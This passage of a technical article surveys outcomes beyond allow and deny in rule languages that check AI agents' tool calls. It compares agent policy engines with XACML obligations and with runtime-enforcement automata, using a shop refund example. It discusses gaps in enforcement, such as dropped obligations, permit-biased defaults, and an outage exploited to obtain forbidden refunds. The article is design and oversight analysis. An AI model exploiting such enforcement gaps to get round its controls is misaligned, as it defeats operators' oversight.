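# Decision Outcomes Beyond Allow and Deny in Rule Languages for AI Agents

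## What a rule decides when an agent calls a tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. The model produces only text, so it needs tools to act outside the conversation. Tools are functions that a developer lets the model call, such as one that queries a database or one that sends an email. A tool call is the agent's request to run a named function with given arguments. Developers can put a checking layer between the agent and its tools and write the checks as rules. Each rule has a condition on the call or its result, and an outcome that applies when the condition holds. A rule language is a notation for writing these rules.

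Access control, the branch of computer security from which these languages descend, has mostly worked with two outcomes, allow and deny. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists this two-valued answer as one of five reasons why existing policy engines do not carry over to agents. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because the older access-control standard XACML could already attach duties to its answers. Still, allow and deny alone do not suit some calls, such as one with a sound purpose but a wrong argument, or one whose purpose nobody can judge until more information arrives. Because blocking every such call would make the agent useless and allowing every one would make it dangerous, languages for agents add outcomes between allow and deny.

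### One call, from proposal to result

For example, an online shop's support agent might have three tools. `lookup_customer` returns a customer's record, with address, past orders and the payment card on file. `issue_refund(order, amount)` sends money back. `send_email(to, body)` writes to any address. A customer reports that the kettle in order 4417 arrived broken and asks for her €60 back. The agent looks her up and proposes `issue_refund(4417, 60)`.

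The enforcement point, a component between the agent and its tools, intercepts and holds the proposed call before it reaches the payment system. It sends a description of the call to the decision point, which evaluates the rules and returns a decision. The enforcement point then carries out that decision. If the decision is to allow the call, the function runs and transfers the money. The tool returns a confirmation number through the enforcement point to the agent, which then proposes its next call, an email telling the customer that the refund is on its way.

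How much a rule can test depends on what the description contains. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for systems that check agents' actions, defines an action as a tuple of six parts:

a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts)

Here t is the tool, op the operation and p the set of parameters; id identifies the person, service account and agent session behind the call, along with their privileges; ctx is the context the session has built up so far; and ts is the time. The context matters most for an agent. An email to an outside address is harmless on its own, but sent just after `lookup_customer` has returned card details, it may be a leak. A rule can treat the two cases differently only if the description includes the earlier call.

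Another difficulty is that a model may phrase the same request in several ways. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) normalises requests before applying the rules. In one illustration, a request to deploy a payments service to production is written as a sentence and as two differently labelled data structures. All three reduce to the same form, so one rule covers them. Checking is quick. The prototype took a median of 2.24 milliseconds to normalise, decide and record, and 9.61 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, though on one workstation and with an artificial workload. Long waits come from carrying out what a decision requires, especially when a person must be consulted.

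A rule can act before or after the function runs. Before it runs, the refund is only a proposal, and a rule can stop it, hold it or change it. After it runs, a rule can change the result before the agent receives it. At either point, a rule can also end the whole run, so that the agent does no further work on this customer's case.

Errico distinguishes a tool call's output, which is what the tool returns, from its effect, which is what changes in the outside world. The timing of a rule's decision matters because hiding the output does not undo the effect. For example, hiding the confirmation number for a €60 payment from the agent does not return the money. Some effects can be reversed, as when a database keeps deleted records for a while, but sending an email cannot be undone.

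Tallam divides the sequence more finely, into seven points: plan formation, context retrieval, tool selection, argument generation, action commit, output return and audit emission. Action commit, when the call reaches the outside world, is the last point at which a system can stop the action without having to compensate for it afterwards. Tallam considers plan formation the most powerful place to intervene, because a rule there could judge a whole sequence of steps before any of them happens, but concedes that most current agent software offers few ways to attach a rule there. Existing systems mostly intervene at the tool call. Rules in Wang, Poskitt and Sun's *AGENTSPEC* (2025) attach to the agent's loop at three points: before an action, after the action has produced an observation, and when the agent finishes its task.

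The position of the enforcement point also limits which outcomes are possible. Errico describes four positions: a gateway on the network, code inside the agent program, a monitor in the operating system's kernel, and a hook provided by a hosted agent's vendor. A kernel monitor is the hardest to bypass, but it can detect only an encrypted connection to a payment provider, while the gateway can read that the call is a refund of €60. The monitor can therefore cut the connection, but it can't correct the amount or show the refund to a manager. Errico does not accept a kernel monitor alone as meeting the specification.

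### Seven outcomes for the shop

Seven outcomes cover most of what published rule languages offer. Each appears here with a rule that the shop might write.

- *Allow* lets the call run as the agent proposed it. Refunds of up to €100 on orders from the last 30 days go through.
- *Deny* refuses this one call and leaves the agent free to continue. The agent may not refund an order that the shop has already refunded in full.
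- *Confirm* holds the call until a person approves or rejects it. A refund above €100, or a customer's third refund in a month, waits for the shift manager.
- *Defer* holds the call until a stated condition or missing fact is settled, with or without a person. A refund on a returned item waits until the warehouse has scanned the parcel.
- *Rewrite* lets the call run with changed arguments. If the agent proposes to refund more than the customer paid, the refund goes out at the price she paid.
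- *Redact* removes or masks part of a tool's result before the agent sees it. The record from `lookup_customer` reaches the agent with only the last four digits of the card number.
- *Halt* ends the agent's whole run. If the agent tries to email one customer's record to another customer, the run stops there.

The first five outcomes apply to a proposed call. Redact applies to a call that has already happened, and halt applies to a call and everything the agent would have done after it.

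### Outcome, decision and obligation

Each rule that applies to a call produces an outcome, but the enforcement point can do only one thing with the call, so a combining algorithm turns the outcomes into a single decision. Suppose the customer with the broken kettle has already had two refunds this month. Her €60 refund falls under the allow rule, and because it is her third, it also falls under the confirm rule. If the shop gives the more cautious outcome priority, the decision is confirm.

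The decision may even be one that no rule contained. In AARM, a rule consists of a matching condition, one of five outcomes, a numerical priority and, if the outcome changes the call, a function that makes the change. When rules of equal priority conflict, Errico requires the system to defer. If one employee writes a rule that allows a refund and another writes a rule of equal priority that denies it, the system defers the refund, although neither rule specified that outcome.

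An obligation is an operation attached to a decision, which the enforcement point must carry out along with it. The shop might attach "enter this refund in the fraud ledger" to every allowed refund. The ledger entry does not settle whether the refund happens; it is extra work that comes with the answer. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a proposed architecture for systems of many agents, write the pairing into the definition of a policy:

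π(I, a, c, x, s) → {allow, deny, modify, approve} × Ω

The function takes as inputs the intent behind the work, the actor and its authority, the capability it requests, the context, and the state of the system. It returns one of the four outcomes and a set of obligations Ω, which may be empty. The paper's examples of obligations include encrypted temporary storage and a ban on outside network connections.

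Some requirements can be written either as an outcome or as an obligation. In the formula, approve means that a further authority must agree before the action runs, which is the same as confirm. Elsewhere in the same document, Sharma and Shah list human approval before a side effect among the obligations. The shop could therefore encode its manager's sign-off as approve with no obligations, or as allow with an obligation to obtain approval first. The manager would notice no difference, but with the second version, a log that keeps only the outcome would record the action as allowed before anyone had reviewed it, and an enforcement point that lost the obligation would pay out without approval. Sharma and Shah forbid the executing side to discard obligations silently, and the shop's protection under the second version depends entirely on that ban.

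The opposite mixture also occurs. In Agent Policy, an open-source rule library, an outcome can be any string, according to the documentation page *Effects*. The engine returns the string unchanged and the developer's program decides what to do with it, which cleanly separates the decision point from the enforcement point. One sample rule gives low-risk background calls the outcome `audit-log`. This seems to be an obligation used as an outcome, because it specifies a log entry but not whether the tool runs. The sample Python program on the same page has no branch for `audit-log` and would stop with an error if it received it.

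### The same words in different languages

Most of these designs are recent proposals by one or two authors, and they do not yet share a common vocabulary. The table lists their outcomes beside the seven outcomes.

| Source | Outcomes in its own words | Nearest of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (AgentSpec) | `user_inspection`, `llm_self_examine`, `invoke_action`, `stop` | `user_inspection`: confirm. `stop`: halt. No match for a model that reconsiders its step or for a preset action |
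| Fatmi (Faramesh) | PERMIT, DEFER, DENY | PERMIT: allow. DEFER: confirm and defer together. DENY: deny |
| Errico (AARM) | ALLOW, DENY, MODIFY, STEP_UP, DEFER | MODIFY: rewrite. STEP_UP: confirm. The rest: same names |
| Tallam (five planes) | pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer, rollback; allow and deny as limiting cases | pause and defer: defer. escalate: confirm, if it goes to a person. modify: rewrite or redact. No match for narrow (fewer permissions) or rollback (undoing) |
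| Sharma and Shah (AOS) | allow, deny, modify, approve, each with a set of obligations | modify: rewrite. approve: confirm. The rest: same names |
| Agent Policy | `allow`, `deny`, `hitl`, `aitl`, `pitl`, `filter`, `ask`, or any other string | `hitl`, `ask`: confirm. `pitl`: confirm by telephone. `aitl`, `filter`: defer, pending an AI reviewer or a safety check |

The meaning of *defer* differs the most between systems. In Faramesh, a deferred call may be waiting for a manager, a policy change or a signal from another system, and deferring a call is the only way to send it to a person. AARM uses STEP_UP for calls that need human approval and DEFER for calls that the system cannot yet judge because context is missing or contradictory, although a person may help to resolve those too. Under Tallam's definition, a deferred call waits until a deadline for a stated condition, such as the completion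 of a device's security check, and no person is needed. If the shop moved a Faramesh rule that defers refunds above €100 to an engine built on Tallam's definitions without changing the word, those refunds would wait for a condition that no one had written down, and the manager would never receive a request.

*Approve* invites a worse mistake, because in the AOS formula it means that an action may not go ahead yet, whereas in ordinary English it means that the action may go ahead. A diagram in the same document lists the possible control decisions as approve, modify or deny, and there *approve* seems to replace *allow*. The scope of *modify* varies. Errico applies it to the parameters of a call, whereas Tallam's version can also change the agent's plan, a search query or a tool's response. Agent Policy's `filter` runs a safety check before the tool runs, though a newcomer might guess that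 it masks the result.

Confirm goes by seven names in six sources: `user_inspection`, DEFER, STEP_UP, escalate, approve, `hitl` (for "human in the loop") and `ask`. The outcomes behind these names also work differently. Under AgentSpec's formal semantics, the agent's run ends when a user refuses an action, so a manager who turned down a €150 refund would also stop the agent from sending the email explaining why. In Faramesh, a manager's approval changes the recorded state of the system, after which the decision point evaluates the call again and may still refuse it.

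Redact and halt are rare outcomes. Only Tallam's modify can change a tool's response. Fatmi deliberately excludes such changes, keeping the decision-making component away from tool outputs so that its failures and complexity do not spread into execution. AgentSpec's `stop` is the only outcome a rule can name that is defined as ending a run. Sharma and Shah also provide for termination, but they assign it to confidence checks and to the component that monitors work in progress, not to the four policy outcomes. Tallam offers a structural argument, without formal proof, that the six primitives cover every decision a production system needs. None of the six simply ends a run, and the nearest substitute would be a pause that is never lifted.

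## What XACML's obligations and advice add to a decision

A committee of OASIS, an industry standards consortium, maintains XACML. Under OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a rule can call for only two outcomes, Permit and Deny. A rule-writer who wants anything else to happen must attach it to one of those two as an obligation or as advice. The committee and XACML's users argued for years about which obligations and advice should reach the enforcement point, and what the enforcement point should do when it cannot carry one out. Both problems arise again in any agent rule language that attaches obligations to its decisions.

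### Four decisions, two effects

An XACML decision point returns one of four decisions. Permit and Deny correspond to allow and deny in the previous section. NotApplicable means no policy covers the request. Indeterminate means the decision point could not evaluate the request, for example because an attribute was missing or a formula divided by zero.

In XACML, a rule's effect can only be Permit or Deny. OASIS defines the effect as the consequence the rule-writer intends when the rule's condition is true. NotApplicable and Indeterminate describe how the evaluation went rather than what the rule-writer intended. A rule yields NotApplicable when its condition is false and Indeterminate when its evaluation fails.

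While combining rules, the decision point tracks what a failed rule could have yielded. It uses Indeterminate{D} if the rule could only have denied, Indeterminate{P} if it could only have permitted, and Indeterminate{DP} if either was possible. Suppose the shop's order history is offline, so the rule against refunding an order twice fails, while the rule for refunds up to €100 yields Permit. Under deny-overrides, the combining algorithm in which any Deny overrides a Permit, the result is Indeterminate{DP} because the failed rule might have yielded Deny. The enforcement point receives only Indeterminate, without the {DP}.

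None of the four decisions means "confirm" or "defer", but XACML can approximate both. OASIS observes that a high-value transaction may need several people's approval, and XACML lets a request name more than one subject. The shop could permit a €150 refund only if the request names the shift manager as a second subject. Approval is then an input to the decision, so the program around the decision point has to obtain it first.

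When facts are missing, the decision point can return Indeterminate with the status code `missing-attribute` and a list of the attributes it lacked. The enforcement point may look them up and resubmit the request. The decision point must not list an attribute that the request already supplied, so the exchange eventually ends in Permit, Deny or a different error. A refund that depends on the warehouse's scan could be handled this way, but resubmission is optional and a rule cannot require it.

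### Duties attached to an answer

OASIS credits the idea of obligations to Sloman, who in 1994 described policies containing actions that must happen, instead of or in addition to actions that may happen. It also credits Kudo, who in 2000 used the term "provisional action" for an operation that accompanies a decision. XACML adopted only the duties that accompany a decision. An obligation arises only when somebody makes a request, so XACML has no free-standing duties such as "delete customer records after two years".

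An obligation has an identifier and, optionally, arguments. In one of OASIS's examples, a physician may write to her own patient's record, provided that the patient receives an email. The Permit would carry an identifier for "send an email" with the patient's address as an argument. Advice has the same form, but the enforcement point may safely ignore it.

OASIS defines no specific obligations, so policy writers and the developers of the enforcement point must agree on what each obligation's identifier means.

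### How an obligation travels up the tree

XACML arranges its rules in a tree. A policy groups rules and specifies a combining algorithm for them, and a policy set does the same for policies or other policy sets. Any rule, policy or policy set can have obligations and advice. Each obligation's `FulfillOn` field specifies which effect, Permit or Deny, triggers it. The equivalent field for advice is `AppliesTo`.

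Under section 7.18 of the standard, the decision point fills in the arguments of a rule's obligations when it evaluates the rule. It passes an obligation up to the enclosing policy only if the rule's result matches `FulfillOn`. After the policy combines the results of its rules, obligations go up another level only if the policy's own result also matches. This continues to the top of the tree, so the enforcement point receives only the obligations from branches that gave the final answer at every level.

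The value of each node is thus a pair, a decision and a set of obligations. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson (2011), in *The Logic of XACML*, formalised the decision half. They reduce a rule to its effect, its target (the requests that it concerns) and its condition, and leave obligations out. With obligations put back, a rule with effect e and a set of obligations B has the value

(e, {o in B : FulfillOn(o) = e}) if the target matches and the condition is true,

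(NotApplicable, ∅) if the target does not match or the condition is false,

(Indeterminate, ∅) if an error prevents the evaluation.

For a policy with obligations B, suppose the combining algorithm evaluates k of the policy's children before it stops, gets the values (d₁, O₁), …, (dₖ, Oₖ) and arrives at the decision d. If d is Permit or Deny, the policy's value is

(d, {o in B : FulfillOn(o) = d} ∪ every Oᵢ for which dᵢ = d).

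If d is NotApplicable or Indeterminate, the set is empty.

The shop's refund rules can form a small tree, with deny-overrides at each level:

- Policy set *Shop*. Obligation on Permit: enter the refund in the fraud ledger.
  - Policy *Refunds*.
    - Rule R1: permit refunds of up to €100 on orders from the last 30 days. Obligation on Permit: email a receipt.
    - Rule R2: deny a refund on an order that the shop has already refunded in full. Obligation on Deny: alert the fraud desk.
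  - Policy *Payments*.
    - Rule P1: permit refunds to a card that is still open. Obligation on Permit: book the amount in the accounts.

The table shows the pairs for the €60 refund on the broken kettle and for a second claim on the same order a week later.

| Node | First claim | Second claim |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | (Permit, {receipt}) | (Permit, {receipt}) |
| R2 | (NotApplicable, ∅) | (Deny, {alert}) |
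| *Refunds* | (Permit, {receipt}) | (Deny, {alert}) |
| P1 and *Payments* | (Permit, {booking}) | (Permit, {booking}) |
| *Shop* | (Permit, {receipt, booking, ledger}) | (Deny, {alert}) |

On the second claim, the receipt and the booking correctly disappear, since no money moves. But the same test can also remove an alert that the shop needs. If *Shop* used permit-overrides, in which any Permit wins, the Permit from *Payments* would override the Deny from *Refunds*. The shop would pay twice, and the fraud desk would receive no alert because the alert was attached to the overridden Deny.

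Section 7.18 has two further effects that a rule-writer could easily miss. First, a rule can yield only its own effect, so an obligation marked `FulfillOn="Deny"` on a Permit rule will never reach the enforcement point. Second, if the decision point cannot compute an argument of an obligation that would otherwise apply, the whole rule becomes Indeterminate. For example, R1 could return Indeterminate instead of Permit because the customer's record lacks the email address for the receipt. Oddly, the same is true of advice, even though the enforcement point is free to ignore it.

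### What the enforcement point does with the answer

Section 7.2 of the standard defines three kinds of enforcement point, which differ in how they treat an answer that is neither a clear Permit nor a clear Deny. The table shows how each behaves if the standard is read literally.

| Answer from the decision point | Base | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit, and it can discharge every obligation | permits | permits | permits |
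| Permit, but it cannot discharge an obligation | must not permit | denies | permits |
| Deny, and it can discharge every obligation | denies | denies | denies |
| Deny, but it cannot discharge an obligation | must not deny | denies | permits |
| NotApplicable or Indeterminate | undefined | denies | permits |

Permitting a request when the decision is NotApplicable, as in the permit-biased column, is risky. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), the draft successor to XACML, warns about web servers that treat NotApplicable as Permit. A web address can take several equivalent forms, so a request in a form the rule-writer did not foresee matches no rule and gets through. The risk is probably greater for an agent's tool calls, because their wording varies more.

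The second row of the permit-biased column also conflicts with section 2.12 of the XACML standard, which requires a conforming enforcement point to deny access unless it can carry out all the obligations. Under section 7.2.3, a permit-biased enforcement point denies only when it receives a Deny, so it would allow the refund without its ledger entry. OASIS labels section 2 as background and section 7 as binding, which favours the reading that allows the refund.

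### A Deny that nobody can carry out as written

The fourth row is the hard case. Suppose the customer makes her second claim while the messaging service is down. The decision is Deny with an obligation to alert the fraud desk, but the enforcement point cannot send the alert. Under section 7.2.1, a base enforcement point "shall deny access only if" it can discharge the obligation, so read literally, the section forbids it to refuse the refund. A permit-biased enforcement point would pay the refund, so anyone able to take down the messaging service could get refunds that the rules forbid.

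Mary Kolencik asked about this wording in October 2004, when it appeared in version 2.0. In the OASIS mailing list thread *Base and Permit-biased PEPs* (2004), a correspondent who signed as Seth advised her to forget that she had read the section. He argued that an enforcement point that cannot discharge an obligation cannot keep its contract with the decision point, so it should not act on the decision at all. That leaves it without a usable answer, and most systems deny in that situation. He concluded that "whenever you can't handle an Obligation, you should probably deny the action". He said the wording was meant to stop developers from building enforcement points that ignore decisions unpredictably, but he thought it confused more than it helped.

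Seth's conclusion is sensible, but it relies on a default that the definition of the base enforcement point does not contain. Version 3.0 kept the wording. In May 2012 Andrea Margheri, a student in Florence who was writing a formal semantics of XACML, raised the problem again. He asked what a base enforcement point decides when it cannot discharge an obligation on a Permit, and whether a Deny in the same situation becomes Indeterminate.

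Hal Lockhart of Oracle, whom OASIS later listed as a chair of the committee, answered in the OASIS mailing list's *XACML 3.0 Obligations* (2012) thread by separating the decision from the action. The standard specifies every decision a decision point can reach, but only part of what an enforcement point does afterwards. If an obligation on a Permit fails, the enforcement point must not permit access, yet the decision remains "Permit with obligations", and the decision point receives no notice of the failure. Lockhart did not answer the question about Deny.

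His distinction matters to anyone who reads an agent's logs. If the enforcement point blocked the kettle refund because the ledger was offline, a log kept at the decision point would still record the refund as permitted. The reader would need a log kept at the enforcement point to find out whether the refund was paid.

For an agent with access to money or customer data, a deny-biased enforcement point avoids the hard case because a Deny stands even if its alert fails. If a Permit's obligation fails, the call fails too, which gives the operator a strong reason to keep the ledger working. But a failed alert on a Deny has no such effect, since the call would have been refused anyway. The alert is therefore mandatory under the policy but no better protected than advice, so an operator that depends on fraud alerts needs another way to check that they arrive.

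### What counts as discharging an obligation

Nick Duan, another participant in the 2012 discussion, objected that obligations make access depend on unimportant services. If a Permit requires an email and the mail server is down, the enforcement point must deny access. He also pointed out that a rule-writer can define an obligation that makes the real permit or deny decision inside the enforcement point. He suggested removing obligations and advice from the standard.

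A committee participant defended obligations in another message on the OASIS mailing list, also under *XACML 3.0 Obligations*. The shop can define "send an email" to mean that the recipient has returned a signed acknowledgement, that the message has left, that it is in a queue, or that a replicated record guarantees it will eventually be sent. Under the queue definition, a mail server outage need not block anything. If the email is desirable but not required, the rule-writer can make it advice, which the committee added in version 3.0 for this purpose.

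That answers Duan's first complaint fairly well, but it does less to answer his second. The defender conceded that some uses of obligations were clumsy, and that policies are easier to analyse when their logic stays in the rules. The manager's sign-off from the previous section, written as a Permit with an obligation to obtain approval, is the kind of hidden decision Duan had in mind, because an automated check of the shop's rules would count the €150 refund as permitted. The defender justified leaving obligations loosely specified by saying that the committee had little practical experience with them and that detailed standards for poorly understood technology are a mistake.

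### Ten permits, ten denials

*New Issue*, a contributor's 2011 message to the OASIS mailing list, describes what happens when a policy has more than one rule of each effect. Suppose a policy uses deny-overrides and has two Deny rules and two Permit rules, each with its own obligations. If a Deny rule fires, the policy returns that rule's obligations and none from the other Deny rule. If neither Deny rule fires, the policy returns the obligations of both Permit rules. With ten rules of each effect, a Permit decision can return ten sets of obligations, but a Deny decision returns only one.

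The cause is in the algorithm's pseudo-code, which OASIS treats as the binding definition. The algorithm evaluates the rules one by one. It records a Permit and continues, because a later rule might still deny, but it stops at the first Deny because nothing later can change the answer. Any remaining Deny rules are not evaluated, so they contribute no obligations.

OASIS also allows the decision point to process the rules in any order, so any applicable Deny rule could come first. It acknowledges that the resulting set of obligations "is not deterministic". Suppose the shop adds a rule R3 that denies refunds on disputed card payments and alerts the legal team. A claim that breaks both R2 and R3 will alert either the fraud desk or the legal team, but not both. Two decision points that fully conform to the standard could load the same file and send different alerts.

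The order of evaluation cannot affect the decision itself, because Ramli and colleagues define it over the set of individual results. For permit-overrides, the decision is the set's least upper bound, which is the lowest value in a fixed ordering that is at least as high as every result. They draw a corresponding ordering for deny-overrides. The obligations, however, depend on how far the algorithm got before it stopped, and a formal model that omits them cannot represent this dependence. The 2011 message made a similar criticism of an earlier formal study by Li and colleagues, who had stated that obligations did not affect their analysis.

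The other algorithms lose obligations in ways that follow from their pseudo-code.

| Combining algorithm | Rules whose obligations come with a Permit | Rules whose obligations come with a Deny |
|---|---|---|
| deny-overrides | every rule that permits | the first rule that denies |
| permit-unless-deny | every rule that permits | the first rule that denies |
| permit-overrides | the first rule that permits | every rule that denies |
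| deny-unless-permit | the first rule that permits | every rule that denies |
| first-applicable | the first rule that applies | the first rule that applies |

The losses are more serious under permit-overrides, which can drop obligations from a call that goes ahead, because obligations on a Permit are often safeguards. Under deny-overrides, the shop loses some information about calls it has already stopped, since obligations on a Deny are mostly notifications.

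Mohammad Jafari gave an example in the 2013 OASIS mailing list thread *Issues Relating to Obligations*. Alice and Bob had couples counselling with the same doctor. They separate, and Alice wants a new doctor, Doris, to see the notes. Either client's consent is enough, which calls for the permit-overrides combining algorithm. Bob consents on the condition that his name and address are removed before any doctor other than his own psychologist receives the notes. If the decision point evaluates Alice's rule first, it returns Permit without evaluating Bob's, and Doris receives the notes with his name and address included.

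Another participant, David, did not regard this as a fault. He argued that if Alice's consent is sufficient by itself and she attached no conditions, Bob's conditions have no bearing on a release she authorised. If Bob should have a say, the policy ought to use deny-overrides, so that he can either forbid access or grant it with his obligation. David treats an obligation as a term of one particular grant, so it does not apply if the system relies on a different grant, whereas Jafari treats it as a requirement of the situation that applies whichever rule supplies the Permit.

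Both readings have legitimate uses, but XACML gives rule-writers no way to specify which one they mean. Under permit-overrides, it does not consistently deliver even David's reading, because an evaluation that happens to start with Bob's rule returns Bob's redaction. Jafari's reading seems the better default for safeguards on an agent's tool calls, since a shop that masks card numbers wants them masked whichever rule permitted the lookup.

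### Proposed remedies

OASIS addresses the unpredictability by fixing the order. Ordered-deny-overrides gives the same decisions as deny-overrides but evaluates the rules in the order the file lists them. The shop's double violation then always produces the same alert, but still only one, so if R3 came second, the legal team would never get its alert in these cases. A rule's position in the file also has an effect that its author may not have intended.

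A second approach is to choose the combining algorithm according to which obligations it collects. A participant named Erik explained in the 2013 thread that deny-overrides collects all the obligations on a Permit, because it continues after each Permit, and that permit-overrides collects all those on a Deny. Jafari called this "tricking" the decision point. It also fails in his example, where the policy needs the decisions of permit-overrides and the obligations from every Permit. He proposed new combining algorithms that account for obligations and, in the longer term, separate functions for combining decisions and combining obligations.

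Stopping early saves time, which mattered for systems handling large numbers of small requests. Lockhart, who took part in the original debate, recalled favouring optimised evaluation, in which the decision point skips any rule it no longer needs. For agents, the time saved is probably trivial. Fatmi's prototype took about two milliseconds to process a call, far less than a language model needs to propose the next one, so a decision point for agents usually has time to evaluate every rule.

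The most thorough proposal in the thread takes obligations out of the access rules. Its author had built what he called an Obligation and Advice Authority, which is a second decision point with its own policies. It works as follows:

1. The ordinary decision point evaluates the request and returns a decision, with any obligations of its own.
2. The program that prepares requests adds this decision to the original request as an extra attribute and sends the result to the authority.
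3. The authority's rules test the request and the decision together. A typical rule has the effect Permit and carries the obligation that its author wants to return.
4. If the authority answers Permit, the program adds the authority's obligations to the original answer. If the authority answers Deny or NotApplicable, the original answer stands unchanged. If the authority answers Indeterminate, the overall answer becomes Indeterminate.

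The authority's rules use deny-overrides and all have the effect Permit, so the algorithm never stops early and collects every obligation that applies. The shop could write "if the decision is Deny and the order is already refunded, alert the fraud desk" and "if the decision is Deny and the payment is disputed, tell the legal team", and both alerts would go out if both conditions held. Bob's redaction would also be kept, written as a rule that applies whenever the decision is Permit and the reader is not his psychologist.

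The design solves two other problems. In XACML an obligation applies whenever its rule does, so an author who wants an alert only for updates to a record has to split a rule that grants both reading and updating into two. The authority has separate conditions for obligations, which makes the split unnecessary. It can also attach obligations to NotApplicable and Indeterminate, for example to raise an alert on any attempt to reach a protected file, whatever the result.

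OASIS has since given the authority its own specification. Its stated purpose is to make obligations and advice easier to manage by determining them separately from the access decision, but some difficulties remain. In the 2013 design, the authority receives the decision but not the rule behind it, so the alert about an already refunded order has to repeat R2's condition, and the two copies can become inconsistent if someone edits only one. A failure in the authority turns a valid Permit into Indeterminate, so a deny-biased enforcement point denies access. The collected obligations can also conflict. If one rule requires the shop to keep a copy of an email and another requires it to keep none, the enforcement point cannot fulfill both, so it denies access.

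### Notices in the 2026 draft

The ACAL draft of 18 February 2026, edited by Steven Legg and Cyril Dangerville, restates XACML's model in a form that does not depend on XML. Rules still have only the effects Permit and Deny, and decision points return the same four decisions. The draft combines obligations and advice under one term, *notice*.

Section 8.16 of the draft changes when a notice is returned. `AppliesTo` now covers both kinds of notice and is optional. A notice without it applies to both Permit and Deny, so the shop can record all its answered refund requests with one notice, where XACML 3.0 needed two obligations. A notice can also have its own condition, so one rule can allow both reading and updating a customer's record but trigger an alert only for updates. This previously took two rules or a separate authority.

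The new condition can make the whole rule Indeterminate. This happens when a notice's `AppliesTo` matches the result but the decision point cannot evaluate the notice's condition. As in XACML 3.0, this includes notices that are only advice. A shop that adds elaborate conditions to optional messages would make its refunds depend on facts unrelated to whether the refund is proper.

As before, a notice reaches the enforcement point only if every level above it gives the same answer, and rules that the decision point did not evaluate contribute none. Where nondeterminism is unacceptable, OASIS still recommends an algorithm such as ordered-deny-overrides. If the decision point stopped at Alice's rule, it would never test a condition on Bob's notice, so adding one would not ensure his redaction. Omitting `AppliesTo` does not extend a notice to NotApplicable or Indeterminate, so an alert for every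 attempt, including those that end in an error, still needs something like the Obligation and Advice Authority.

Like XACML 3.0, the draft defines no standard obligations, so the shop can invent a notice called `manager-approval` and program its own enforcement point to call the shift manager. If the shop later moved its policies to another vendor's enforcement point that did not recognise the name, the new enforcement point would have to refuse every refund that carried the notice.

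## Refusing one call and halting the whole run

After a deny, the agent receives a message instead of the tool's result and goes on to its next call, perhaps an email explaining why there is no refund. A halt ends the run, so the agent makes no further calls. XACML has no equivalent of halt because its decision point evaluates each request separately and does not represent runs. Runtime enforcement theory, which studies programs that monitor other programs and intervene, began with halting and later added the refusal of single actions.

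### Monitors that can only halt

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it observes a program one step at a time and can intervene only by terminating the program before a forbidden step. The monitor can base its decision only on the steps so far, not on what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only policies that meet three conditions.

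1. The policy judges each run by itself. "The agent treats customers alike, whatever their surname" fails this condition, because checking it means comparing a run with others that never took place.
2. No continuation can repair a violation. If P̂(σ) means that the sequence of actions σ complies with the policy, then ¬P̂(σ) ⇒ ¬P̂(σ′) for every σ′ that begins with σ.
3. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps.

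Policies that meet all three are called safety properties. For example, "The shop never refunds an order twice" is a safety property. "An email follows every refund" is not, because a run that ends right after a refund violates it, but one more call to send the email would have fixed that.

Schneider's first example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The shop's rule against outside emails after `lookup_customer` has returned card details has the same form. The monitor needs two states, "no record read" and "record read". A lookup moves it to the second state, which has no transition for an outside email. If the agent proposes such an email, the monitor halts the run.

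### Dropping and adding actions

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) treat the monitor as a machine that reads the actions a program attempts and outputs the actions that take effect. They call Schneider's kind of monitor a truncation automaton and define three more powerful machines.

- A *truncation automaton* passes each action on unchanged or halts the program.
- A *suppression automaton* can also drop an action and carry on with the next.
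- An *insertion automaton* can add actions of its own or halt, but it cannot drop an action and carry on.
- An *edit automaton* can drop, add and halt.

Halt therefore corresponds to truncation and deny to suppression. An XACML obligation, such as the entry in the fraud ledger, corresponds to an insertion.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker hold every enforcer to two principles. Let E(σ) be the enforcer's output when the program attempts the run σ, and let ≅ relate sequences that amount to the same thing, such as closing a file once and closing it twice. For every possible run σ:

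Soundness: P̂(E(σ))

Transparency: P̂(σ) ⇒ E(σ) ≅ σ

Soundness means that everything the enforcer lets happen complies with the policy. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) describes transparency as stepping in only when necessary. Soundness alone is easy to achieve by blocking everything, because the empty run complies with every policy in this framework. Ligatti and colleagues call enforcement conservative if it is sound, and effective if it is also transparent. Their strictest standard, precise enforcement, also requires the enforcer to pass on each action of a compliant run before it reads the next one.

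Suppose the shop's agent mistakenly proposes the kettle refund twice before emailing the customer. The shop has two rules: an order gets at most one refund, and a ledger entry must come directly before each refund. The agent has no tool for writing to the ledger, so only the enforcement point can make the entry. In the table, the truncation and suppression automata enforce the first rule, and the edit automaton enforces both.

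| The agent proposes | Truncation automaton | Suppression automaton | Edit automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_customer` | lookup | lookup | lookup |
| `issue_refund(4417, 60)` | refund | refund | ledger entry, refund |
| `issue_refund(4417, 60)` | halts | nothing | nothing |
| `send_email` to the customer | never reached | email | email |

All three automata track which orders have been refunded. At the repeated refund, the truncation automaton has no transition, so it stops. The suppression automaton has a transition marked "−", which means it outputs nothing and continues. At the first refund, the edit automaton outputs the ledger entry without using up the refund, moves to a state that records the entry, then reads the same refund again and lets it through.

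With truncation, one duplicated call prevents the customer's email from being sent. But dropping single calls can mislead the customer. If the suppression automaton also enforced the ledger rule, it would drop both refunds but let through the email saying that her money was on its way. This output is sound, because neither rule mentions emails. A real agent could write a different email once it learned that the refund had failed, so the outcome depends heavily on the information it receives with the refusal.

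### The same policies, different losses

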